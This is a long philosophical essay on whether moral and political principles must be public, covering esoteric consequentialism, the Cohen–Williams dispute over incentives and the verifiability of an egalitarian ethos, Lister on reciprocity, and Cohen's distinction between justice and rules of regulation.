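Cholbi thinks the usual objections to esoteric morality fail. One objection is that it is unfair to hold people to standards they are not allowed to know, but a consequentialist can decline to blame them for falling short. Cholbi also separates esoteric theories from indirect ones, which let people decide by simple rules while knowing the principle behind them. An esoteric theory requires some people not to know the principle.

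His own objection concerns evidence:

1. Any moral theory imposes benefits and burdens on the people who live by it.
2. The theory is justified only if this distribution is justifiable.
3. The people who bear a burden are usually best placed to know how heavy it is.
4. Nobody can therefore justify the distribution without consulting them.
5. If they find it unacceptable, the fault may lie anywhere in the theory, so they should be able to examine all of it.

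The third step is plausible. Cholbi's examples include giving birth, watching a companion die in combat, and living under casual surveillance as a member of a persecuted group, which are all hard for outsiders to assess. He allows that people can misjudge their own burdens. Dickens's Scrooge, for example, finds ordinary moral demands excessive and overlooks what he demands of his clerk.

Getting from the fourth step to the fifth is harder. The housing committee could ask each member how badly a move to a smaller flat would affect her, and then revise its scale in private. Cholbi answers that insiders who rely on outsiders' judgement of their own burdens have little ground to ignore outsiders' judgement of the rest of the theory. But he concedes that outsiders have no special authority about the rest and probably judge it less well than insiders do, which looks like a good enough ground for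 ignoring their judgement of it. His argument supports consulting people better than it supports telling them the principles.

Cholbi says that his demand does not rest on respect for persons, because he wants a reason that consequentialists can accept. If rulers happened to find the right distribution without consulting anyone, his argument would imply that they were not entitled to be confident about it, but not that they had wronged anyone by keeping their principles secret.

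### An application to climate change

Voiron and Puumala (2025), in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, propose a use for secrecy outside government. A single Sunday drive for pleasure seems to emit too little to harm anyone, so act-consequentialists may have no climate-related reason to condemn it. If everyone reasons this way, the results are terrible. To meet the Paris Agreement's two-degree target, the average person's emissions need to fall to about two tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2050. The French average was 10.8 tonnes in 2017, and Voiron and Puumala cite an estimate that changes such as adopting a plant-based diet and driving less could cut it by 2.8 tonnes.

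One proposal is that consequentialists should promote "faux principles", for example that everyone should minimise their emissions whether or not doing so makes a difference. They could also exaggerate the moral importance of individual emissions and refrain from criticising other people's useful but mistaken arguments. The proposal might permit someone who publicly urges restraint to secretly fly on holiday.

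Voiron and Puumala rule out deception about facts, and doubt that researchers should ever use these methods in their research. One of their examples fits poorly with the ban on factual deception, because it concerns how emissions cause harm, which is a factual question. They would let a campaigner tell the public that the average American's emissions cause great suffering or death to two future people, without explaining that these emissions do harm only together with everyone else's.

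They answer the publicity objection by saying that their proposal coerces nobody and does not change the basic principles of justice. This may well exempt private campaigners from Rawls's condition, but it would not exempt a state that did the same. A government that taxed fuel and had schools teach a faux principle to win support for the tax would be coercing people while misleading them about the reasons.

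Voiron and Puumala add that a secret practice can have a public justification, as an intelligence agency's secrecy does. But people know that spies keep secrets, and can treat what spies tell them with caution. A faux principle may be worded exactly like a sincere one, so citizens who learned that campaigners sometimes defend principles they do not believe could not tell which ones to discount, and might come to distrust them all.

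### Publicity as one good among others

A consequentialist can also value publicity for its own sake, by counting it among the things that make an outcome good. Brink wrote that whether people should teach and recognise a theory depends partly on the intrinsic value of its being public.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer describe one way a consequentialist can count secrecy as a harm even if nobody discovers it. Suppose you want your friends' honest opinion of your work, but they praise it to spare your feelings and you never find out. You have lost nothing if a good life consists in pleasant experiences, but if it consists in getting what you want, your life has gone worse than you think. Most people presumably do not want politicians to deceive them about the principles those politicians follow, so on the second view undiscovered secrecy harms them. Sidgwick could not have said this, because he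 thought only states of consciousness are good in themselves.

This loss depends on how much people care, so citizens brought up to have no interest in their rulers' principles would lose nothing if the rulers hid them. A consequentialist can avoid this result by counting public knowledge of the principles as good whether or not anyone wants it.

She can then find fault with the secretive society in the fixed-results test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each society has 100 units of value from well-being and that publicity adds 10 units of value. The open society scores 110 and the secretive one 100, so the secretive one is worse even though nobody in it is less happy, less free or less safe.

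But if secrecy raises well-being to 111, the secretive society is better by one unit, and the consequentialist has to recommend it. She can make publicity worth 50 instead of 10, but then a gain of 51 from secrecy will outweigh it. No one has to gain much, since a slight convenience for each of several million people could add up to enough.

She could try to avoid this by ranking publicity above every other good. De Lazari-Radek and Singer mention this view as a possible exception to their claim that consequentialists must accept esoteric morality, but say they know of nobody who has defended it. The view would require a government to let a famine continue if it could end the famine only by hiding the principles of justice. It also would not protect the eleventh province from deception, because deceiving that province makes openness possible in the other ten.

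Philip Pettit's republicanism, which Eggleston discusses, has the same structure. Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, meaning that nobody has arbitrary power over you, not even a kind master who never uses it. He treats this freedom as a goal for the state to promote, so he allows the state to tolerate some domination where that most effectively reduces domination overall. His theory therefore doesn't rule out Government House outright, though his definition of freedom seems to.

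Someone who thinks each person has a claim to publicity may still allow secrecy to prevent a famine. But she would not allow it for one extra unit of well-being, or think that openness elsewhere compensates the eleventh province. Even in the famine, she would say the government owes the people it deceived the truth as soon as it can safely tell them. A consequentialist who values publicity would recommend telling them if the benefits, including the good of their knowing, outweighed the harm of disclosure.

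## Cohen and Andrew Williams on incentives and public rules, 1992 to 2020

A society can announce its principles of justice to everyone and still have no way to tell whether people are following them. Philosophers came to this problem through a dispute about high pay. Cohen (1991) argued in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, lectures published in 1992, that people who really accepted Rawls's principles would not demand extra money for using their talents. Andrew Williams (no relation to Bernard Williams) replied in 1998 that nobody could check whether people were meeting this standard, and that Rawls's principles therefore do not cover it.

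### Why the talented want more

Rawls's *difference principle* says that inequalities must benefit the least advantaged. In March 1988 Nigel Lawson, Margaret Thatcher's chancellor of the exchequer, cut Britain's top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 per cent. A defender of the cut could say that talented people produce more when they keep more of their pay, and that the worst off then benefit through better jobs or higher tax revenue. If that is true, the difference principle seems to support keeping the rate at 40 per cent.

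Cohen accepted the difference principle and did not dispute the factual claims behind the argument for incentives, but he asked what makes them true. He answered that talented people produce less at the higher tax rate because they choose to, much as strikers do. They would need no special incentives if they were wholly committed to the difference principle themselves. On the argument for incentives, they are therefore outsiders to the community that upholds the principle. Cohen compared such incentives to a public health service that sells superior care to rich patients and spends some of the proceeds on everyone else. Poor patients gain, but only because other people were already much richer.

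Cohen objected to high rewards for talented people who could do the same work for less but refuse to. He did not object to extra pay for especially unpleasant jobs or to incentives that help people out of a poverty trap, and he did not discuss returns on capital.

Andrew Williams (2009), in *Justícia, incentius i constructivisme*, illustrates the dispute with the incomes of three people:

| Arrangement | Worst off | Middle | Best off |
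|---|---|---|---|
| No unequal incentives | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unequal incentives | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Egalitarian ethos | 400 | 450 | 500 |

In the first arrangement, people choose jobs for their own satisfaction. In the second, incentives draw the talented into more productive work, and everyone becomes richer. In the third, people share an *egalitarian ethos*, Cohen's name for attitudes that lead them to pursue equality in their own economic choices. The most talented person then does the more productive work for 500.

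Whether incentives satisfy the difference principle depends on whether the third arrangement counts as a real alternative. The worst-off person does well with 200 if the alternative is 100, but badly if it is 400. The only obstacle to 400 is what the talented are willing to do, and Cohen thought people who accept the difference principle cannot treat their own unwillingness as a fixed fact. Williams calls the principle "lax" if it governs only public policy, and "strict" if it also governs people's choices at work. Cohen held that Rawls's own reasons support the strict version.

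The ethos does not require saintliness. It allows extra pay for burdensome work, and it gives each person a "prerogative" to pursue her own interests to a reasonable extent, which presumably explains why the incomes in the third row are not quite equal. Williams then imagines that the talented lose their commitment to the ethos and hold out for 800. The others ask them:

1. Has your work become so hard that you would be worse off than the rest of us on less than 800?
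2. Is it too difficult for you to work as hard for 500 as you would for 800?
3. Would doing so cost you so much that we cannot reasonably expect it?

The talented answer no each time. The others may still vote to pay them 800, because the others have no better option. On Cohen's view, these voters are putting up with other people's failure to act justly, and the resulting distribution is unjust.

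### The tests for a public rule

Rawls could reply that the difference principle applies to the basic structure, not to the decisions individuals make within it. Cohen answered with a dilemma about the family, where custom rather than law often settles who does the housework. If the basic structure includes everything that deeply affects people's lives, it includes family customs, but also the habits of talented people in the labour market. If it includes only institutions backed by legal force, Rawls's principles cannot condemn an unjust division of work at home, and Cohen thought that limit arbitrary.

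Williams proposed a definition that avoids both results. The basic structure consists of deeply influential public rules, whether or not the law enforces them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the tests that a principle must pass to supply such rules:

- The principle must not depend for its success on anyone's ignorance, either of the principle itself or of the fact that others know it.
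- Its demands must be determinate, which means clear enough to direct people's conduct.
- Its demands must be accessible, so that people can actually obtain the facts they need in order to comply.
- Other people must be able to verify compliance, at least roughly and in the aggregate.

Rawls used the test of accessibility to explain why justice should distribute goods such as income and liberties rather than happiness. Nobody can measure happiness accurately enough for citizens to apply a principle that distributes it.

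In the housing cooperative, the rule "clean the stairs every fourth Saturday" passes all these tests, but "do as much for the building as someone in your position fairly should" passes only the one about ignorance. Everyone could know the second rule, and know that the others know it, without being able to tell whether the woman on the third floor had done enough.

Cohen's ethos resembles the second rule. To follow the ethos, an engineer would have to know which of the jobs open to her does most for the least advantaged, which depends on how the whole economy works. She would also have to know whether her prerogative allows her to take a different job she likes better. Anyone who wanted to criticise her choice would need the same information about her.

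Other people could not reliably check how the talented answer these questions. Williams stipulates honest answers, but a real worker who wanted 800 would have strong reason to say yes. The first question requires comparing how burdensome she finds her work with how burdensome other people find theirs. To check the second, an observer would have to distinguish what she cannot do from what she does not feel like doing. Even a person who knew all the facts about her might be unable to answer the third, because there is no agreed measure of how much self-interest is reasonable.

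Estlund (1998), in *Liberalism, Equality, and Fraternity in Cohen's Critique of Rawls*, was concerned with how much inequality the ethos would permit, but his argument also makes compliance look even harder to check. He argued that if Cohen lets people favour themselves to some extent, Cohen must also let them favour those they love and attend to other moral concerns. In Estlund's example, Paul earns about $30,000 a year running a small restaurant and dreams of becoming a doctor in a poor area. His brother Peter keeps house for them both and would like to be a musician. Paul would work as a doctor for about $30,000 if he were considering only himself, but he holds out for $100,000 so that Peter can pursue his ambition too. Estlund thinks that this motive does not make the resulting inequality unjust. But a doctor who wanted the money for a yacht could also claim to be supporting a brother,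 and his patients could hardly find out whether that was true.

Williams argued that some informal ethoses are public enough to belong to the basic structure, including an ethos of equality between men and women at home. His definition therefore lets Rawls condemn injustice in the family without condemning incentives.

It is less obvious why a principle of justice has to be verifiable at all. Williams argued that if Rawls is right that principles of justice should help people to cooperate in a well-ordered society, then the principles should apply only to conduct that public rules can regulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy* (2024) treats this kind of cooperation as one of the ideals Rawls starts from, not as a conclusion that the parties in the original position reach. Mason (2012), in *What Is the Point of Justice?*, similarly traces the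 dispute to what Rawls and Cohen each wanted principles of justice for. Rawls judged them partly by how well they could govern a society, and a principle governs badly if people need a lot of hard-to-get information to apply it. Cohen did not think that principles of justice had to serve any such purpose.

Williams admitted that some readers might find the ideal of well-ordered cooperation unsound, or irrelevant to choosing between conceptions of justice. He claimed only that Cohen had not refuted Rawls on Rawls's own terms.

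### Good faith in wartime and at the sink

Cohen replied in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008) that justice can require people to try in good faith, even when nobody can tell exactly how much they ought to do. His example was Britain during the Second World War, when everyone was supposed to "do his bit" for the war effort. No one could say exactly how much sacrifice this required. Many people could not tell whether their neighbours were sacrificing enough, and some could not tell whether they were doing so themselves. Cohen thought it absurd to conclude that justice therefore required nothing of them. It was enough that people could make "a reasonably efficacious societywide good faith effort".

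His other example uses Williams's exception for the family to argue against him. Suppose a couple accept that a wife should not do more housework than her husband without good reason. The husband says his back hurts too much to do the washing-up. To judge his excuse, his wife would have to know how bad the pain is, and then compare everything else each of them does and puts up with. The domestic ethos looks no easier to verify than the economic one, yet few people would give it up for that reason. Paula Casal defended Cohen on this point in *Marx, Rawls, Cohen, and Feminism* (2015), writing that justice here requires "good-faith efforts, not omniscience" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

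The examples show that an ethos can be worth having even when nobody can police its details, but they are weaker evidence that Cohen's would work. A husband and wife see each other every day, so she will probably notice if he complains of a bad back but still plays football. Strangers in a labour market have no such opportunity. Wartime Britain also had conscription and rationing, so public rules allocated many of the heaviest burdens and people had to rely on good faith only for the rest. They also expected the war to end, whereas Cohen's ethos would have to last.

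The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a compromise on behalf of Williams's side. We can do without public rules when the burdens of good-faith efforts are much smaller than the benefits. A husband loses little by doing his share of the washing-up, and wartime sacrifices, though sometimes large, helped to win the war. As the burdens grow relative to the benefits, it becomes more important for people to know what they owe and whether others are doing their share. One reason is that a conscientious person may do too much, such as spending her life in a gruelling job because she failed to realise that her prerogative entitled her to a pleasanter one. Another is that someone who makes large sacrifices can reasonably want to know that others are not exploiting her. According to the entry, this reply is incomplete, partly because it leaves open what to say when burdens and benefits are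 about equal.

Williams's figures happen to describe such a case. When the ethos replaces incentives, the best-off person loses 300, while the worst-off person gains 200 and the one in the middle gains 50. The loss is larger than the combined gains. Cohen could answer that a gain to the worst off matters more than an equal loss at the top. He could also question the starting point, because the best-off person gains 400 under the ethos compared with a society where everyone has 100. So the compromise doesn't settle the original dispute, although it explains why the washing-up case seems easier than the labour market case.

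### Openness and verification

Cohen's egalitarian ethos does not depend on secrecy. Schools could teach it, newspapers could praise it, and every citizen could accept it knowing that the others do. It would then satisfy the part of Rawls's publicity condition that rules out Sidgwick's secret morality. If Williams is right, it fails only the further requirement that people be able to work out what it demands and verify one another's compliance. An objection to secret principles is therefore not necessarily an objection to Cohen's.

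In *Publicity and Egalitarian Justice*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2008) also doubted that Rawls held a publicity requirement strong enough to exclude Cohen's version of the difference principle, and he could not see how Rawls's reasons for publicity would lead to one. He argued that, on some interpretations, the difference principle can forbid unequal incentives and still satisfy a more modest requirement. He also considered extending Cohen's criticism from workers to consumers, whose combined purchases might also fall under the difference principle. This extension would require more information and so strengthen Williams's objection.

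The aggregate version of the verification test suggests one form a modest requirement could take. Just as clean grass shows that walkers generally take their litter home, figures for pay and output could show that talented people in general are still working productively for 500. If they began to hold out for 800, everyone would see the change in the figures, but the figures would not show the reason for it. Their work might have become harder, or they might have stopped caring about equality, and on Cohen's view holding out would be unjust only in the second case.

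Lippert-Rasmussen's doubt about Rawls's reasons seems justified when we consider the best argument for the intrinsic reading, that free persons must be able to examine the institutions that coerce them and form their characters. Cohen's ethos involves no legal coercion. It would form people's characters, but citizens could examine this influence if their schools taught both the ethos and the reasons for it. They would not need to know why a neighbour had turned down a promotion. Williams can argue more plausibly that a person cannot freely endorse a demand whose content she cannot work out. Even so, people endorse the duty to be a good parent without being able to say exactly where it stops.

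On the instrumental reading, Williams's objection depends on how people would behave. Suppose that everyone in the society with incomes of 400, 450 and 500 does her share in good faith, and that the arrangement lasts although nobody can verify it. An instrumentalist then has no complaint. Even if many people cheated and the worst-off person ended up with 300, he would still have more than the 200 he gets with incentives. The instrumentalist would have to show that an unverifiable ethos tends to decay until the worst off have less than 200, or that it does other serious damage as it decays. That may be true of a large modern economy, but it doesn't follow from the definition of a public rule.

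Williams needs the intrinsic reading if he is to exclude the ethos whether or not it works, and that reading must cover verification as well as disclosure. Cohen needs much less, since on the instrumental reading he can recommend the ethos wherever good faith is effective enough. He could even agree that being able to verify one another's compliance is valuable in itself, as long as its absence does not make a distribution unjust. He later argued that publicity lies outside justice altogether.

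### Bearing burdens alone

The most promising argument that verification matters for its own sake starts from the person who makes the sacrifice. Suppose a doctor takes a demanding post for 500 when she could have held out for 800, and wonders whether other talented people are doing the same. Her doubt may matter for its effects, because the ethos will collapse if such doubts lead her and others to give up. But even if she is too conscientious to give up, it seems unfair that she should carry a burden that others avoid when they could share it.

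This unfairness doesn't depend on how long the ethos lasts, so an instrumentalist would overlook the doctor's complaint about it. But it does depend on what the others do, not on what she knows about them. They treat her fairly if they all do their share, even if she can't tell, and unfairly if they deceive her into thinking they do, however confident she feels. This kind of fairness is a reason to want compliance, but it makes verification useful only as a way of finding out whether the others comply, or perhaps of sparing her the risk.

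Andrew Lister has given an account on which the knowledge matters too. In *Justice and Reciprocity* (Lister 2010), he asked why a duty to share fairly should depend on whether others would do likewise. David Hume had imagined a decent person who falls among ruffians and need not respect their property. Perhaps the duty lapses because respecting their property would ruin him. In that case it lapses because it demands too much, and the ruffians' unwillingness matters only because it makes the duty more demanding. Or perhaps respecting their property would be pointless, since rules of property exist to benefit everyone and one person cannot achieve that alone. Neither explanation works well for sharing income, because a rich person could often afford to share alone and would still reduce inequality by doing so.

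Lister concluded that the point of distributive justice is to establish a relationship in which people recognise one another as equals, not to reduce inequality as such. If you share with me but I would never share with you, our incomes may become more equal, but we do not have that relationship, because it requires both of us to be willing to share. The duty to share therefore depends on a reasonable assurance that those who can reciprocate will do so. A severely disabled person who cannot contribute fails no one and keeps a full claim to a share, but someone who could contribute and refuses is in a different position.

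Lister did not make every duty conditional in this way. We must not torture even torturers, and we must save a drowning man at little cost to ourselves even if he would not have saved us. In these cases a life or terrible suffering is at stake, as well as the relationship. He thought inequality between two people who both live comfortably is a concern mainly because of what it may show about how they regard each other.

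In *Publicity, reciprocity, and incentives* (2019), printed in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, Lister applied the idea to the debate between Cohen and Williams. He partly defended Rawls's position, arguing that reciprocity is an intrinsic feature of social justice and "not simply a requirement of stability". According to Queen's University (2025), where he teaches, his later book treats reciprocity as a limiting condition on other duties, rather than as a psychological fact or a duty in its own right.

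This gives verification a role that fairness alone did not give it. The doctor and her colleagues may all be showing restraint, but if none of them can tell restraint from laziness or a lack of better offers, they can hardly recognise one another as equals through it. Yet Lister asks only for reasonable assurance rather than proof, and figures for pay and output, together with a general habit of trust, might sometimes provide it. His argument therefore supports Williams's conclusion more strongly in a society of strangers than in a small, close community.

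Lister thinks that people in a large society need institutions to provide the assurance. He compares them to the hunters in game theory's stag hunt. Each hunter would rather help to catch a stag than catch a hare alone, but he will go after the hare if he suspects that the others won't turn up. People who want to share fairly may likewise hold back because they are unsure what counts as a fair share or what others are doing. Tax laws set a public standard, and penalties reassure people that others will comply, as Rawls expected them to do even in a well-ordered society. Once such institutions exist, Lister thinks talented people may accept market wages within them.

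The philosopher Seana Shiffrin offers a case that tests this permission. A racist employer prefers white workers, and a white applicant uses that preference to negotiate a higher salary than her colleagues'. She surely acts wrongly, even if she has no assurance that anyone else would refrain. If she may not exploit the luck of her race, it is hard to see why a gifted surgeon may exploit the luck of his talent. Lister answered that the applicant's advantage comes from an unjust preference, and that using it helps keep other people in a second-class position. Wanting a good surgeon is not unjust. In the 2019 article he explained such unconditional duties by saying that we owe some duties to third parties as well as to the people they primarily concern. His reply separates the two cases well enough in a society whose taxes already satisfy the difference principle, but it is less persuasive where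 high pay itself leaves the badly off with a lower standing than everyone else.

It also matters whose reciprocity the surgeon is waiting for. In discussing global justice, Lister denied that a rich country may refuse to share with poor ones because other rich countries refuse. He wrote that the relevant question is whether the poor countries would share if their positions were reversed. By the same reasoning, a surgeon who owes restraint to the worst off could not excuse himself by pointing to greedy colleagues. He would have to ask what the worst off would do if they had his talents. A tax system gives him some assurance that they would share, because it would tax them too. Under an ethos he can rely only on their good faith, though he might have fair reason to trust it if they had all grown up with the same ethos.

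## Cohen's claim that publicity governs rules and not justice, 2008 to today

Besides appealing to good faith, Cohen gave Andrew Williams a more radical answer in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008). Even if nobody can verify what an egalitarian ethos requires, as Williams claimed, Cohen thought this might be an excellent reason for a society not to adopt the ethos as a rule, but no reason to think that justice requires less. On his view, publicity and stability matter when people choose rules to live by, but do not affect what justice is.

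Cohen made this case in three chapters. In chapter 6 he argued that the most basic moral principles do not depend on facts. In chapter 7 he argued that the original position cannot identify such principles of justice, because its parties are choosing rules for a society. In chapter 8 he returned to Williams and publicity.

### Principles that depend on no facts

Estlund (2016), in *G. A. Cohen's critique of the original position*, explains the argument of chapter 6 with an example. Hitting people is normally wrong, partly because it hurts them. But this fact counts against hitting only because hurting people is wrong, and hurting people would still be wrong if people were so tough that blows didn't hurt. Cohen thought that beneath any principle that depends on a fact, we can eventually find one that depends on none.

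Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, sets out the general argument in three premises:

1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, something explains why it does.
2. The explanation includes a more basic principle, which we would still accept if we stopped believing the fact.
3. Such explanations cannot go on for ever.

It follows that every principle that depends on facts reflects one that does not. Cohen contrasted these fact-independent principles with *rules of regulation*, which a society adopts for their expected effects. He borrowed a phrase from Robert Nozick, who called such a rule "a device for having certain effects". A speed limit outside a school is an example. The right limit depends on how quickly cars can stop and how carefully children cross the road, but the reason for protecting children doesn't depend on those facts.

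Mandle objects that we are most confident of moral judgements that take familiar facts for granted. Cohen admitted that it is bewildering to ask which principles would suit people whose lives lasted twenty-four hours. Tom Hurka answered in a comment on Mandle's post that we should distinguish what explains a truth from what gives us evidence for it. Gravity explains why a ball falls, though we learned about gravity by watching things fall. In the same way, judgements about ordinary life might lead us to a principle that would hold whatever life was like. This seems right, so our difficulty in imagining very different worlds need not undermine Cohen's argument.

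But the argument does much less damage to Rawls than Cohen thought. Estlund points out that Rawls could accept a deeper principle, that institutions should follow whatever principles the parties in the original position would choose given the facts. This principle doesn't depend on facts, even though what it requires varies with them. Adding it would leave Rawls's two principles unchanged.

Publicity can survive in the same way. Someone might hold, as a basic principle of justice, that people who can understand the terms on which others coerce them are entitled to know those terms. We need facts to tell whether this principle applies to someone, but the principle does not rest on those facts. Cohen therefore needed a further argument to exclude publicity from justice.

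### Justice among other values

Cohen thought there are many basic values, including fairness, compassion and efficiency, and that they often conflict. Johannsen (2015), in *On the Conceptual Status of Justice*, illustrates one consequence with the example of a poor country that cannot afford an expensive school system. The country shouldn't try to build one, but good schools remain desirable there, so people can reasonably regret the decision and the government should take small steps towards better schools.

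Cohen held that a society may have good reason to accept some injustice for efficiency or stability, but that doing so does not change what justice is. Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Constructivism (Chapter 7)*, explains that Cohen objected to the original position because its parties weigh all these considerations together. He allowed that some version of it might be a good way to choose rules of regulation, but denied that it could be used to determine what justice is.

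Williams describes fundamental principles of justice, in Cohen's sense, as "robust", because they do not depend on contingent facts, and "pure", because they reflect no value but justice. Rules of regulation can depend on facts and on any number of values. Cohen could therefore agree with almost everything Rawls said about the usefulness of publicity. He thought political philosophy was ultimately concerned with "not what we should do but what we should think", even where the answer makes no practical difference.

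### The argument in six steps

Williams reconstructed Cohen's case as an objection to his own defence of Rawls, which limits the difference principle to conduct that public rules can regulate. Williams called the objection the "alien factors" reply, because it treats publicity as foreign to justice:

1. Rawls's theory holds that unequal incentives can satisfy fundamental principles of distributive justice.
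2. The justification of fundamental principles does not depend on contingent facts.
3. The justification of fundamental principles of justice does not appeal to any requirement unrelated to justice.
4. Williams's defence of Rawls depends on facts about people's limited information and on how well principles satisfy requirements of publicity.
5. The requirements of publicity are unrelated to those of distributive justice.
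6. The defence can therefore support only rules of regulation, not fundamental principles of justice.

If the argument works, Williams has shown at most that a society may be right to allow unequal incentives, not that they can be fully just.

Cohen's argument depends mainly on step 5, the claim that publicity is unrelated to distributive justice. Without it, Cohen could still say that Williams's principles are not fundamental, because they depend on facts about what people can find out. But those principles might follow from a deeper principle of justice that itself requires publicity. Step 3 adds little on its own, since Rawls could agree that a principle of justice should not rest on anything irrelevant to justice and still deny that publicity is irrelevant.

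Anyone who thinks a just society owes its members openness will reject step 5, so Cohen needs further support to use it against them. He found that support mainly in cases where a policy seems sensible but less than fully just.

### Storm damage and tax bands

One of Cohen's cases concerns public compensation for storm damage, and Estlund discusses a simplified version of it. In an example with invented figures, Ann and Bob own identical houses. Each year there is a one in ten chance of a storm that would do $3,000 of damage to a house without shutters. Shutters cost $100 a year and prevent the damage. Ann buys them and Bob does not.

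The government could choose one of three schemes:

- **Full compensation.** The public pays for all of Bob's repairs. He never pays anything, while Ann pays $100 a year and also contributes to his repairs through her taxes.
- **A flat deductible.** Bob pays the first $200 after a storm. This costs him $20 a year on average, so he still has no financial reason to buy shutters, though some owners with cheaper precautions will now take them.
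- **Inspection.** Assessors find out how carefully each owner prepared, and the government reduces compensation for those who were careless.

Inspection deals with Ann's complaint best. But suppose inspection costs $500 a year for each house. Without shutters, the average damage is only $300 a year, so the government would spend more on investigating people than on repairing their roofs. The government should probably choose the deductible. Cohen agreed, but thought that inspection would still be more just. He did not need to assume that Bob was trying to exploit anyone, since Bob may just have compared the costs.

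Inspection is expensive in this example because it is hard to tell how careful people have been. Applying the deductible requires only facts that everyone can check, such as whether a storm damaged the roof and what the repairs cost. The deductible is therefore a good public rule, while the principle that people should bear the costs of their own carelessness is a poor one. Choosing between them is much like choosing between taxing high earners and relying on their egalitarian ethos.

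Estlund doubts that the example shows what Cohen wanted it to show. If inspection is more just because people should bear the costs of their own choices but not of bad luck, the example assumes *luck egalitarianism*, Cohen's own view of distributive justice, which Rawls rejected. Cohen could instead rely on the simpler claim that a scheme's total cost has nothing to do with its justice. He argued that justice concerns how people fare compared with one another, which a total doesn't show. Estlund replies that an account of justice can compare people and also consider total costs, just as a pie must have a crust but can also contain pumpkin, which has none.

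Estlund thinks Cohen assumes that justice is one of several considerations a society has to balance against each other. Rawls can say that justice is the right way of balancing them. Cohen found this assumption overwhelmingly intuitive but offered little else to support it.

Ann's reaction gives him some support. If an official told her that inspection would cost her more than it saved, she might accept the deductible for that reason, but she could still naturally say that Bob was getting away with something. People evidently distinguish between a fair scheme and a scheme that is worth having. But this does not show that a society with the deductible is to that extent unjust, because Rawls's principles assess a society's main institutions together and leave most details of taxation and insurance to its legislators.

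Cohen's example of tax bands raises the same difficulty. Someone whose property is worth a dollar more than his neighbour's may fall into a higher band and owe much more tax, yet owe no more than people far richer than he is. A finer scale would be fairer but might cost too much to run. A commenter on Mandle's post, dsquared, replied with the example of a tax on beards. The law would have to draw an arbitrary line between bearded and clean-shaven men, but that line would hardly be what made the tax unjust. This is a fair point against treating every arbitrary line as an injustice, but it doesn't show that tax bands are fair to the man who is a dollar over.

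### Justice that does not last

Cohen treated stability the same way as publicity. On his view, a society can be just now but very unlikely to remain so. Suppose the housing cooperative allocates its flats exactly as it should, but depends on a few elderly members to keep the others honest. Everyone expects the others to start selling flats to the highest bidder once those members die. The cooperative would then have a good reason to look for a more stable arrangement, perhaps one that allocates flats slightly less fairly but keeps more people loyal, although this year's allocations would still be just.

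The example shows that a just society need not last. Rawls could agree, because for him stability is a property of a conception of justice, not of a particular society. If a just society falls to an invading army, its conception of justice may still be stable.

A harder case for Cohen is a principle that people turn against because their society has adopted it. Strict economic equality would be such a principle if, wherever a society adopted it, the next generation came to resent it, even after learning the arguments for it and thinking them over. Rawls would count this as a serious defect in strict equality as a conception of justice. Cohen could say that justice still requires equality, and that people have turned out to be bad at living justly.

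Whether the next generation's resentment is evidence about justice depends on why they resent the principle. Estlund worries that the original position may adjust justice to suit "bad facts", such as widespread selfishness or bigotry. If people resent equality because each wants to be richer than the neighbours, it would be odd to conclude that justice permits inequality. Rawls's parties assume that everyone will comply with the principles they choose, which excludes some vices, but Estlund is not sure that it excludes enough. If people instead resent the principle because it makes them neglect their own children, they may have noticed that it is too demanding, and their resentment would then be evidence about what justice requires. Cohen could accept stability as evidence in this way without making it part of justice.

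None of this settles whether citizens' support must be of the right kind. The example of the fragile cooperative concerns how long justice lasts, not whether reasoned conviction or the police sustain it. Cohen could accept Rawls's later view that a government without citizens' reasoned support lacks legitimacy, since an objection to a government's legitimacy need not be an objection to its justice. But he would have to reject Rawls's further claim that a conception that cannot win such support is unreasonable, at least if "unreasonable" means wrong about justice.

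### What principles of justice are for

In his comments on chapter 7, Mandle argues that Cohen misdescribes Rawls. Rawls was looking for fair terms of cooperation between free and equal people who disagree about how to live, and did not use "justice" to mean whatever is best overall. He claimed that securing those terms is more important than proclaiming the glory of God, preserving a culture, or achieving a particular distribution of welfare. That claim is substantial, but it would be trivial if justice were simply the best overall balance of values.

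The philosopher Chris Bertram answered Mandle as he thought Cohen would, by arguing that Rawls says he wants fair terms but uses a procedure that trades some fairness for publicity and stability. On this view, a society may be right to accept less fairness for much more stability, but it should not call the result fair.

Bertram's answer assumes that we can tell what is fair before we consider whether anyone knows the terms. This is plausible for deciding who should get which flat, but less so for a music competition whose judges use a sensible standard but refuse to tell the competitors what it is. Even if the same person would have won had the standard been public, the others could say the judges did not treat them fairly. Bertram might reply that the prize went to the right person and only openness was missing, but the competitors would probably think openness was part of the fairness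 they were entitled to.

Johannsen thinks a disagreement of this kind underlies the whole dispute, namely whether fairness is a matter of how people decide who gets what or of what they end up with. He sides with Cohen because he thinks we cannot say what makes a procedure fair without relying on some idea of a fair result. That may be true of a procedure for dividing a cake, but the obvious reason for telling the competitors the standard is that someone is judging them by it, and this reason does not seem to depend on the result.

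Mandle uses another of Cohen's examples to question whether justice is only a matter of what people end up with. Food falls from heaven, and people share it equally because they think this is right. One day an extra piece lands on Jane's plot. She cannot move it, but she can destroy it, and she does so because she thinks it unfair to have more than anyone else. Cohen called her "a remarkably just person" and did not consider her foolish. Mandle changes the case so that everyone lives alone, nobody can communicate, and only Jane knows about the extra food. He says she would then be simply foolish to destroy it, because justice gives people no reason to act where they cannot interact.

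Many readers will probably agree with Mandle about the second case. If they are right, justice depends on relationships between people as well as on what each person has, and it is easier to see how openness between them could be part of justice. But the example does not establish that it is, since people can interact every day under rules that some of them do not know.

### Williams on the missing kind of principle

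Williams conceded to Cohen that Rawls's principles are neither robust nor pure, because the parties take account of limited information and prefer principles that people can understand and apply. In the Dewey Lectures, Rawls had said that the parties will accept a rough guide that ignores some relevant differences, because citizens are more likely to comply with it willingly.

But Williams denied that this turns Rawls's principles into rules of regulation. A society adopts a rule of regulation as a means to something else, and can drop it when it stops working. Only the imaginary parties in the original position choose Rawls's principles, while for actual people the principles determine which facts count as reasons of justice. Cohen himself had acknowledged that some principles are neither fundamental principles nor rules of regulation, so he could not infer that a principle is one just because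 it is not the other.

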